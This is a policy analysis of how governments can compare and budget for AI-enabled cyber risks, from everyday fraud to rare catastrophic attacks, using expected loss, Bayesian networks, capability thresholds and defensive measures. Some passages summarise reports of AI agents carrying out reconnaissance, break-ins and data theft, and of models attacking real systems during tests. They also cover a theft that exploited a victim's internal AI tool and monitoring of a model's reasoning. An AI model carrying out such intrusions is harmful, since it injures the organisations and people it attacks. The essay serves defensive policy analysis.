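Lim writes that autonomous AI-driven attacks "remain largely aspirational". She treats the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. She considers the breach of nine Mexican agencies more representative because one person directed every stage. The latest development she discusses is the launch of Mythos Preview in April.

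Anthropic's September report makes "aspirational" hard to defend. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it, often through several agents that handled reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft. Anthropic says this approach has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software now provides much of the set-up. In one case, an attacker suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens for more than 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

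But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic doesn't say how many operations it disrupted in total, but suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000, and that it published the 20 most notable, 12 of which were run by AI. AI would have run 60% of the published cases but possibly as little as 1.2% of the total. So Lim may be right that most attacks still depend heavily on people, even though autonomous attacks clearly occur.

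The answer also depends on what "autonomous" means. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. If an attack is autonomous only when nobody directs it, the September report contains little evidence of one, and the clearest examples are still the models that attacked real systems during tests in the summer. If AI only has to run most stages after a person picks the victim, Lim's description is out of date. The second meaning matters more to defenders, because an attacker who only picks victims and checks the results can attack many at once.

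Lim's advice is better supported than her description. The same criminal group got much of its initial access by searching 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Better handling of those credentials would have blocked much of that access, however much of the searching AI did.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the Bybit theft and about three times what North Korea stole in all of 2025. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, according to *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

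According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), the attackers spent months working their way into Binance's systems. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, describes a multi-stage attack that began with a fake interview and involved an employee's compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the hackers used a tampered developer tool.

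This attack was operational in its methods. North Korean hackers have long posed as recruiters, and none of the reported steps required a gated model or a large stock of zero-days. But it also looks strategic, because a state stole an amount equal to 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025 in a single operation.

The effects on other people don't settle the matter either, because whether a theft stays one company's problem may depend on how much money that company has in reserve. Slashdot reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 3 November, so the company bore most of the direct loss. But customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion within about two days of withdrawals reopening on 1 November, according to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026). Binance could evidently pay, but a weaker exchange might have failed, and its customers' losses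 could then have spread to other firms.

AI's role in the theft is also unusual, because the only reported step that clearly involved AI was the use of Binance's internal tool, and that AI belonged to the victim. The National Academies treat attacks on AI separately from attacks that use AI as a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems that companies have built into sensitive work. Neither the two strategic categories nor the four operational ones properly cover attacks that exploit the victim's own AI.

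It is also hard to say how much the tool helped the hackers. The Bybit theft suggests that North Korean hackers could steal more than a billion dollars through one developer's laptop, without hijacking the victim's AI. The Binance tool may have let them into systems they could not otherwise have reached, or saved them a few weeks. Binance also had far more to steal than most companies.

If risks are classified by what would have reduced them, the theft was mainly an operational risk. Tighter limits on what employees' computers and internal AI tools could access would probably have helped more than any restriction on frontier models. The case therefore supports Lim's ranking, and North Korea is one of the attackers she expected to gain most from AI. But it also shows that operational risks can be large, and that a policy aimed only at strategic risk could miss one of the largest losses on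 record.

### Who puts what first

All dates below are in 2026. Only some of these analysts rank the risks explicitly, so for the others the table gives the risk they stress most.

| Who | When | What they put first | On what measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | February | Phishing and deepfakes | How likely AI is to have contributed to recent trends |
| Lim, for CSIS | April or later | Faster and cheaper ordinary attacks | Methods seen in actual attacks |
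| NSA and the other Five Eyes agencies | June | Frontier models | Capability expected within months |
| National Academies | June | Faster work at key stages of an attack | How much AI speeds up attack compared with defence |
| OpenAI and the letter's other signatories | August | Increasingly capable models worldwide | Attacks expected in the coming months, especially on essential services |
| Anthropic | September | Greater speed and scale across all stages | Notable attacks that Anthropic detected |
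| Respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | September | Finding and weaponising flaws | Share of the cyber respondents who rated it a critical risk |

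## How can frequent small losses be compared with rare large ones?

The standard way to compare them is to convert both into an expected annual loss, by multiplying each event's chance of happening in a year by the loss it would cause and adding up the results. But for the worst attacks the chance is a guess, and which kind of loss ranks higher often depends on that guess.

### Expected annual loss

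In symbols, if event *i* has probability *pᵢ* in a given year and would cause a loss of *Lᵢ*,

expected annual loss = *p₁L₁* + *p₂L₂* + *p₃L₃* + …

For events that happen many times a year, the expected number of events replaces the probability when calculating expected loss. The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025, with an average loss of $20,700, for a total of $20.9 billion.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a country's essential systems would cost $1 trillion, about 100 times the American estimate for NotPetya. If the chance of such an attack were about 2.1% a year, or once in 48 years, its expected annual loss would also be $20.9 billion. If the chance is higher, the attack is the bigger risk.

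If we compare the attack only with the $893 million of losses in complaints that mention AI, the break-even chance falls to about 0.09% a year, or once in 1,100 years. At a 0.5% annual chance, the expected loss from the attack is $5 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of all reported losses but more than five times the AI-linked ones. People who agree on every number can therefore still disagree about which risk is larger, depending on whether they count all losses or only those linked to AI.

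For decisions about AI, it makes sense to count only the losses AI adds, whether they are frequent and small or rare and large. If the trillion-dollar attack had a 0.5% annual chance without AI and a 0.7% chance with it, AI would add 0.2 percentage points, or $2 billion a year in expected losses, not the full $7 billion. The $893 million is only a rough proxy for what AI adds to everyday losses.

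### Heavy tails and missing precedents

Most cyberattacks cost little, but a few cost so much that they dominate the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. The Binance theft alone was about three times as large as everything North Korea stole in 2025. Anyone budgeting from past averages in September 2026 would have badly underestimated the losses.

A made-up example shows why an average of past losses can understate expected losses. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a year cost more than $1 million each, and that attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. One attack a year would cost more than $1 billion, and one a century more than $100 billion. Attacks costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion would add about $2.3 billion to the expected annual loss, the same as those costing between $1 million and $10 million. Yet about 90% of ten-year records would contain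 no attack above $100 billion, so their averages would leave out that $2.3 billion.

If attacks became only five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, each tenfold range would add twice as much expected loss as the one below it, and most of the expected loss would come from the largest attacks. Records can show how quickly attacks become rarer across sizes that occur every year, but not whether the same pattern continues at sizes that have never occurred.

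The lack of a trillion-dollar attack is also weak evidence of how likely one is. If the chance were 2.1% a year, there would still be a 53% chance of going 30 years without one, compared with 97% if it were 0.09% a year. Most of the record so far comes from years when attackers had no useful AI models.

### What money leaves out

A total in dollars leaves out deaths unless someone assigns them a dollar value. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI company xAI's framework treats an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equally bad implies a value of $10 million per life. xAI may not have intended this, but any government that compares attacks on hospitals with investment fraud has to put some value on a life, even if it never states one.

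Adding up dollar losses also ignores who bears them. A loss of $20,700 could be a pensioner's entire savings but would barely affect a bank. Counting the two losses as equal understates the harm of everyday fraud.

Lost trust is even harder to price, and both kinds of risk can cause it. A long failure of the payment system might make people doubt their banks. Years of scams using cloned voices might do the same, if people stop believing genuine calls from their bank's fraud department. Harms that are hard to price are therefore not all reasons to give more weight to catastrophes.

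### Should catastrophes get extra weight?

Measured by expected loss, $1 trillion lost in a single year is no worse than $20.9 billion lost every year for 48 years. Most governments would much prefer the steady losses, with good reason. Banks and insurers can plan for steady losses, whereas one enormous loss could bankrupt the insurers meant to cover it. Damage from a large attack also spreads. If the power stays off for long enough, water pumps and telephone masts stop too, which slows repairs because the crews need water and telephones.

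An analyst can include this by assuming that harm grows faster than the loss. Suppose harm is proportional to the loss raised to the power 1.2, so that doubling the loss causes 2.3 times as much harm. The break-even chance for the trillion-dollar attack would then roughly halve, from 2.1% to about 1%. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the attack's probability, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

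The case against giving rare large losses extra weight is that a guess could then decide everything. An official who wants a larger budget could imagine a $100 trillion attack with a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $100 billion a year, nearly five times all the losses reported to the FBI. With a 0.001% chance, it would be $1 billion. Nobody can determine from today's evidence which guess is closer, or test either one within a lifetime. The money would come out of programmes for people who are certain to lose their savings this year.

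Ignoring unprecedented attacks still means guessing their probability, because it treats that probability as zero. It seems reasonable to give extra weight to a catastrophe's size, for which there are arguments people can examine, but only if someone can describe the steps that would lead to the catastrophe and test some of them. The AI Security Institute tests some steps of this kind on simulated networks, but no comparable evidence supports a 0.001% chance of losing $100 trillion.

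### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose Bayesian networks as a probabilistic way to judge when an AI-related cyber risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, arrows show which nodes influence others, and each node's probabilities depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, software updates the others.

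Their example is a network that models whether an employee opens a phishing email. It combines attackers' advantages, such as an AI model's command of language, with defences such as email filtering. A much simpler version for the kitchen-equipment maker, with invented numbers, starts with an 80% chance that the attacker's model writes well. If it does, 70% of its emails are credible, and otherwise only 20% are. Overall, 60% are credible (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2).

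| | Credible emails | Crude emails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all emails sent | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of passing the filter | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that an employee opens one that arrives | 20% | 5% |
| Sent, delivered and opened, as a share of all emails | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Employees therefore open 5% of the emails that the attacker sends. If a test proved that the model writes well, the figure would rise to 5.75%. If the firm halved the share of credible emails that pass its filter, the figure would fall to 2.6%. With these numbers, the filter affects the result much more than any remaining doubt about the model. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If an employee has opened a malicious email, there is a 96% chance that it was credible.

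This example stops at an opened email, which causes no loss by itself. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) extend the method to expected annual losses. Their networks include the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and the damage from each successful attack. They use AI models' benchmark scores to estimate how much AI helps attackers, both for the best models of the time and for a hypothetical model that gets the highest possible score on their indicators.

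Barrett and colleagues assume that an attack fails unless every stage in their model succeeds, so small improvements at each stage multiply. With five stages and a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60%, nearly 8% do. This is a strong assumption, because real intruders skip stages when they can. Jackson and colleagues also point out that treating each stage as either a success or a failure leaves out partial successes.

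There is often little data for estimating these probabilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it were a small data set. Suppose an expert thinks employees open 5% of such emails, and we count that opinion as 100 emails, 5 of them opened. If a later exercise sends 300 emails and employees open 45, or 15%, the combined estimate is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%, which is much closer to the exercise's result than to the expert's estimate.

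That works for phishing because a firm can run an exercise whenever it likes. For an attack that shuts down a national grid, nobody will ever collect the 300 observations, so the answer stays close to the original opinion. Jackson and colleagues argue that a network still helps with unprecedented events because building one forces people to say what would have to happen first. I agree with the weaker version of that claim. The network's numbers are still guesses, but critics can challenge a particular number instead of a general feeling of dread.

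The method is also far from ready to set policy. Jackson and colleagues have built only toy networks, and they say there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. Someone has to keep the network up to date, and some of the available data come from security companies that may exaggerate threats to sell products. Even a perfect network would not settle how much risk is too much, which they call a societal question, not a statistical one.

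### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid estimating losses. They decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and add safeguards when a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains this choice in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It considers thresholds based on risk the most direct option but too difficult to apply reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Thresholds based on capability are a compromise between these two options.

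These thresholds let a company act before anyone gets hurt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Without having to estimate the cost of a cyberattack, it paused whatever internal work with the model didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions.

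But a threshold gives only a yes or no, and doesn't measure how likely harm is or how large it would be. Many companies' wording is also vague. Several frameworks refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for attackers, and the Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on what "significant" means. A few companies have used numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity, but later dropped the figure.

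Most of these thresholds also leave out frequent small losses, which is a bigger problem for our comparison. They cover zero-days, hardened targets and fully automated attacks. Meta's framework was an exception in January 2026, because it included widespread damage from automated scams. A model that raised the losses reported to the FBI by 5% would cause about $1 billion of extra damage a year, as much as xAI's threshold for a catastrophe, and it could do this without finding any zero-days. The Forum lists as an open question whether a company should worry more about giving a little help to a great many novices or a lot of help to one attacker.

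Companies also write the thresholds, judge their own models against them and can change them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework while Astra was close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI may have good reasons to revise its rules after their first real test, but outsiders can't assume that such a threshold will stay the same.

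Anthropic has largely moved away from fixed limits. The first version of its policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead requires regular risk reports that explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic covers levels of cyber risk in a separate compliance document.

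Weighing benefits against risks is closer to what a government has to do, and it does not require assuming that danger begins at one exact point. But it also gives the company more room to justify the conclusion it wants. Anthropic itself writes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) has the narrower purpose of deciding which misuse deserves attention first. Guru and colleagues used it to rate the 832 banned accounts. The score is the sum of ratings for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact.

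Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. That is right for expected loss, because an attack that can't happen causes no loss, but it is less useful for an investigator. Suppose a curious beginner accidentally gets a coding tool to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. With invented scores out of 10, the case might get 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, so the investigator never sees the case, whereas adding them gives 17, which ranks it above a case that scores 5 on all three.

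Adding the scores can also mislead. A determined criminal with a highly destructive plan might score 10 for threat and 10 for impact even though the model gave no help. The total of 20 would rank this person above the beginner. The score can therefore help an investigator decide whom to look at, but it is a poor measure of uplift.

Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They checked one possible weakness and found that leaving out users' technical skill hardly changed the ranking. But a score of 60 doesn't mean twice the expected loss of a score of 30, and a finance ministry couldn't work out how much money is at stake by adding up the scores of 832 people.

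### How much risk does the next dollar remove?

Even a perfect ranking of risks by size wouldn't settle a budget, because a huge risk may be one that money can barely reduce. What a government needs to know about each measure is

risk removed per dollar = (expected loss without the measure − expected loss with it) ÷ cost

Suppose, again using invented figures, that a government can spend $100 million a year on either reducing fraud or preventing the trillion-dollar attack. The fraud programme would cut the $20.9 billion of reported losses by 2%, saving $418 million, or about $4.20 for every dollar spent. The other programme would cut the chance of the attack by a tenth. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the programme would save $100 million a year on average, or $1 for every dollar spent. If the chance is 1%, it would save $10 for every dollar.

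The two programmes are equally good if the probability is about 0.42%. The government therefore only needs to know whether the probability is likely to be above or below that figure. If every serious estimate falls on the same side, it doesn't need to settle the exact number.

The better choice can also change as money is spent. The first $100 million for fraud would probably go on the easiest improvements, and the next $100 million might cut losses by only another 0.5%, saving about $104 million. It would then be better to spend the second $100 million on preventing the large attack, even if the chance of that attack were only 0.2%. A government might sensibly fund both programmes, and it should count both benefits of any measure that reduces both risks.

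The resources a security measure uses are usually much easier to determine than the risk it removes. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. To judge whether that is worthwhile, we would also need to know how many dangerous actions the monitoring stops and how much damage they would have done.

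## Which measures should governments put first?

Governments should start with measures that make attacks fail or do less damage, regardless of who carries them out or which AI model helped. Phishing-resistant logins, fast updates and tested backups reduce both operational and strategic risk, and the evidence for some of them is good. But they do almost nothing to protect people who are tricked into sending money to scammers, and they don't determine who may use the strongest models, so both of those problems need separate funding.

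### Eight measures compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements, because the same measure can cost far more and take far longer in a hospital than in an office.

| Measure | What it helps against | Who pays first | Time to take effect | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins | Both risks, but not scams | Employers | Months | Strong |
| Automatic updates | Both, once a patch exists | Software makers and users | Months, or years for old equipment | Moderate |
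| Network segmentation | Both | Network owners | A year or more | Weak, mostly case histories |
| Money and staff for open-source maintainers | Mostly strategic | Governments and technology companies | Months | Weak |
| Duties on software makers | Both | Makers, then their customers | Years | Mostly forecasts |
| Duties to stop or repay fraud | Operational | Banks, telecoms firms, platforms | A year or two | Strong for repayment, weak for prevention |
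| Incident reporting | Neither directly | Victims and the state | A year or more | Weak |
| Recovery planning | Both | Network owners | Months | Moderate |

### Logins that survive a convincing lie

A password or a six-digit code sent by text message works for anyone who types it. If the new employee at the kitchen-equipment maker types both into a lookalike page, the attacker can enter them on the real page within seconds. A security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop, instead signs a message that includes the address of the page asking for the login. The real site rejects a signature made for the lookalike address, so the attacker can't use it to log in even if the email fools the employee.

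Security keys don't become less effective as AI writes better phishing emails. Researchers at Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego reported in 2019 that security keys stopped every automated, bulk and targeted attempt to take over accounts in their study. Text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. In the summer of 2022, employees at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, typed their passwords into very similar fake login pages. The attackers got into Twilio but not Cloudflare, where every employee had to use a key.

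Attackers will look for ways around passkeys. They can phone the help desk and ask for a new login, or steal the token that keeps an employee logged in. Passkeys also don't protect a pensioner who is tricked into logging in to her own bank account and transferring her savings to a fraudster.

### Updates, barriers and backups

The WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Automatic updates would have protected many of those machines. But they can also cause outages, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Suppliers can limit such accidents by sending each update to a small share of machines first. A hospital that can't allow automatic updates on a scanner can usually allow them on its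 office laptops.

Deadlines also seem to help. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has set federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw that attackers are known to use. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed these flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Some of that difference would exist without deadlines, because administrators already have reason to fix the flaws under attack first.

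The case for dividing networks into compartments rests mostly on attacks on networks that had too few. NotPetya spread so far inside Maersk that the company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Compartments would probably have contained some of the damage, but it's hard to say how much they help on average. The security controls on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network only delayed GPT-6.2 Astra. Barriers therefore mainly slow attackers down, which helps little unless somebody responds to the alarms.

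Maersk recovered partly by luck. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the malware wiped every copy of the data that controlled logins across the company except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline. Recovery planning means deliberately keeping such a copy where intruders cannot reach it, and practising how to restore from it. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, ransomware victims whose backups were compromised faced median recovery costs of $3 million, against $375,000 for those with intact backups. Firms with intact backups probably had better security in other ways too, so the eightfold difference overstates the effect of backups alone. Backups also cannot restore the secrecy of stolen data.

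### Paying for repairs to shared software

OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code makes up 70–90% of modern software. Repairing it would cost little relative to how widely it is used, at least for the flaws that Anthropic has reported. Between May and November, reports exceeded known patches by about 550 a month. If one engineer can check, fix and release four a month (an invented figure), 138 engineers would stop the backlog from growing, and another 93 could clear the existing 4,458 reports in a year. At $150,000 each, these engineers would cost about $35 million a year.

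Hiring 231 engineers is easier than getting volunteer maintainers to trust changes from strangers. In 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan exploited that trust. After years of helpful contributions to a compression tool called xz, the attacker had become a co-maintainer and added a hidden way to break into other people's machines. The original maintainer had been struggling to keep up alone. Steady pay for people the maintainers already know might therefore do more good than a sudden supply of outsiders.

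Much of the help from AI companies comes as credits for using their models, which are more useful for finding flaws than for getting tired maintainers to accept fixes. OpenAI has also tried to supply people through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the models' findings and test patches, and maintainers decide which patches to accept. The programme covers 41 projects, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) takes its question from a Politico Europe reporter who was writing about a recent run of outages.

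### Duties on software makers, and reports of incidents

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies that sell products with software in them pay for repairs. It became law in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Updates must install automatically by default where that suits the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

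The Act largely exempts volunteers who write open-source code without selling it. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Receiving a fix could save the maintainer work that a report alone would not.

It is too early to know whether the Act works. In 2022 the European Commission, which proposed the law, forecast that it would save companies €180–290 billion a year in incident costs, against total compliance costs of about €29 billion. The Act will do little to protect the kitchen-equipment maker's old metal press, because most of its duties apply only to products sold from December 2027 on.

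Incident reporting doesn't stop attacks by itself, but it would fill some of the gaps in evidence that make these risks hard to rank. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 strategy by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams, proposes that CISA design a system for tracking breaches. A new government-funded research centre would run it, remove companies' names and publish trends every quarter. To help rank AI risks, the forms should also ask what evidence there was that the attacker used AI, and what for, because a simple "AI" checkbox would have the same problem as the FBI's figures.

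Reporting often takes time from the people trying to stop the attack. A database of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target, as dozens of security experts warned in 2023 when the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft. Governments can reduce that worry by promising not to use what they learn for spying. CSIS recommends that the US government not keep any zero-days it finds while reviewing new AI models, because a rival could find the same ones within months. The current US process for deciding such cases relies on a board that meets monthly, as *Preparedness can't wait* (Świeboda, 2026) points out, and was designed for individual flaws.

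### Making somebody else pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the receiving bank now has a reason, mostly absent before, to close the accounts that criminals use to collect the money.

The rule clearly gets money back to victims. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that banks returned about 88% of the losses covered by the rule in its early months. The evidence that it prevents fraud is much weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases of this fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied for only the last three months of 2024, and the money lost fell by only 2%. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again, by 8%, but losses rose by 12%, so fraudsters seem to have been getting more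 from each victim.

Critics worry that customers who expect repayment will take less care. But the rule lets banks refuse to repay people who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable, and most people would want to avoid being defrauded even if they expected a refund. A more serious weakness is that banks bear the whole cost while online platforms keep the fees from adverts for fake investments, even though UK Finance says about 70% of cases start online.

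Australia passed a law in 2025 that places duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms together. EU negotiators agreed that November to make platforms compensate banks in some cases where the platforms leave up reported fraudulent content. Both approaches are sensible because they put the cost on companies that can act before the victim reaches a bank. They would still miss much cryptocurrency investment fraud, where the money may leave the banking system before anyone complains.

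### Four programmes for governments

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October 2026) asks governments to require the developers, hosts, deployers and users of frontier models to secure the systems they control. It builds on the company's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", before strong offensive abilities become widely available. The duty on developers is a fair response to the Hugging Face incident, which no customer could have prevented. It is harder to see how a firm with one person for all its IT would meet the duty on users.

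CSIS makes a longer list of recommendations to Congress and the White House. Congress would require, or at least strongly encourage, organisations to find and patch flaws, and would fund this work in open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. The government would set a security baseline for the software it buys, and contractors would have to meet it six months later. Procurement rules can be changed quickly because they need no new law, and a supplier that improves its product for a ministry will usually sell the same version to private companies.

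CSIS also wants the 30-day review of new frontier models to become compulsory above a training-compute threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute a poor guide to danger, so a fixed threshold could miss a small model tuned for hacking. Thirty days is also short unless the tests already exist, since the AI Security Institute needed five months to build its hardest cyber range.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) is more pessimistic. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who wrote the current version of the standard that encrypts most web traffic, thinks nobody can practically stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can get round safeguards or use open-weight models. He therefore wants policy to focus on the harm that follows misuse. He also wants trusted developers to keep producing open-weight models, so that people don't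 have to rely on untrusted suppliers, who may have trained their models to misbehave.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, helps governments choose measures by giving officials questions to ask in seven areas, from diplomacy and finance to law enforcement and intelligence. It also recommends more wargames, more AI expertise in government, tougher critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in defence. The framework is most useful before a crisis, when ministries still have time to discover that each expected another to act. It can't determine how much a government should spend on any of these measures.

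All four programmes assume that attackers will have capable AI, so defences have to work even if access controls fail. OpenAI, CSIS and RAND also want stronger public institutions. The programmes differ most over how much to expect from controlling the models. OpenAI and CSIS want to use the time before attackers catch up, while Rescorla thinks existing models are already good enough to matter and that attackers currently have the advantage. Rescorla treats deepfake fraud as a problem in its own right, but CSIS has no proposal for repaying or protecting fraud victims.

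### Who would pay?

OpenAI has made the largest offer. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants used within about six months. Water companies, grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers have priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of the $1 billion is cash.

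A water company can use credits to have a model review its old code, and OpenAI says some utilities used earlier help to find and fix flaws without stopping the water supply. But credits can't pay for a new pump controller or a second IT worker, and a utility that builds its defences around the free service may face a full-price bill in the spring. Public money should therefore go first to staff, equipment and upkeep, which a company selling AI has little reason to fund.

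CSIS proposes splitting the cost among Congress, philanthropists and a voluntary group of technology companies. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the strategy. CSIS also says that small firms are better protected when they move their data to large cloud providers, such as Google. That is probably true for many firms, but moving also makes more of them depend on the same few companies, which is a strategic risk.

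### Three ways to divide the effort

A government could spend most where recorded losses are highest. This is the easiest policy to defend to the public, because the victims already exist and the results show up in the next year's figures. Investment fraud would get far more funding than it does under most cybersecurity strategies. The best objection is that recorded losses can't include events that haven't happened yet. A government that followed the 2016 figures would have spent little on defending against attacks like NotPetya, which came in 2017.

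Insuring against the worst case means paying now to make a national disaster less likely or less severe, even if it never comes. The argument is strongest for measures that take years to build, such as a way to run a power grid by hand, because it is too late to start on them once the power fails. But a government can't easily tell whether this spending is working, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the money helped or not. Past alarms also give some reason for caution. The security researcher Saxe (2026) observes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers have been able to deceive people with AI for a few years, but this hasn't transformed their operations. Saxe thinks that defenders, who outnumber attackers and control the software under attack, would gain more from wide access to strong models than from restrictions. Świeboda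 favours controlled release but rejects a licensing system, partly because licensing could leave many civilian infrastructure operators without the best tools.

The remaining option is to start with measures that help against both risks. This lets officials act without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Even OpenAI, which has unlimited access to frontier models, takes this approach. Its president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is investing both in "doing the basics correctly" and in AI-based defence.

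This option can also become an excuse to neglect other measures. Almost any security project can be described as helping against everything, so a ministry could spend its whole budget on keys and backups and report steady progress. That would do nothing for the pensioner who made the transfer herself, and nobody would have decided which hospitals should have access to a gated model, or what to do if another government cut them off. A second problem is that many organisations still haven't adopted the basics after decades of expert advice. More advice won't change that, but a duty, a deadline or a paid engineer might.

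Starting with shared measures is still the best of the three options, provided the government sets aside fixed amounts for fraud and for strategic work before spending the rest.

### One allocation worked through

Suppose a country with American levels of reported cybercrime has an extra $1 billion to spend in one year. All the prices below are invented.

| Spending | $ million | How the sum is made up |
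|---|---|---|
| Security keys for staff at essential services | 200 | 2 million people at $100 each, including set-up |
| Protected backups and a full practice recovery | 200 | 1,000 organisations at $200,000 each |
| Engineers for patching and segmentation | 150 | 1,000 people at $150,000 each |
| Open-source repair | 50 | $35 million for engineers, $15 million for checking reports |
| Fraud | 250 | Investigators, victim support, and a shared system for blocking numbers and accounts |
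| Strategic work | 100 | Testing models, arranging access for essential services, national exercises |
| Reserve | 50 | Unspent until the evidence changes |

Shared measures get 60% of the money. The fraud money would pay for itself if it cut the $20.9 billion of reported losses by 1.2%. The strategic money would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack by 0.01 percentage points. Both reductions sound small, but anyone trying to check the results could verify only the cut in fraud losses.

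The $600 million for shared measures is about one and a half times the estimated cost of the ransomware attack on Marks and Spencer. The measures would have to prevent at least two attacks of that size a year, or a larger number of small ones, to save more money than they cost. Counting the harm from disrupted hospitals would make the spending easier to justify. Security keys last several years, so in the second year most of the $200 million for them could go to organisations that the first round missed.

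The table leaves out the duties on banks, platforms and software makers because they cost the treasury little. They are still expensive for the country, since companies pass much of the cost on to customers. A government short of money will be tempted to rely on these duties for everything, but a duty to patch doesn't help a small water company that has nobody to do the patching.

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon would move money from fraud to strategic risks, and someone who trusts only recorded losses would do the reverse. Both could keep the first four rows almost unchanged.

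### Signs that should change the balance

Officials should decide in advance what would make them move the reserve, because every department will claim it after a frightening headline. The wargames that Hodgson and colleagues recommend would be a good place to agree on these conditions.

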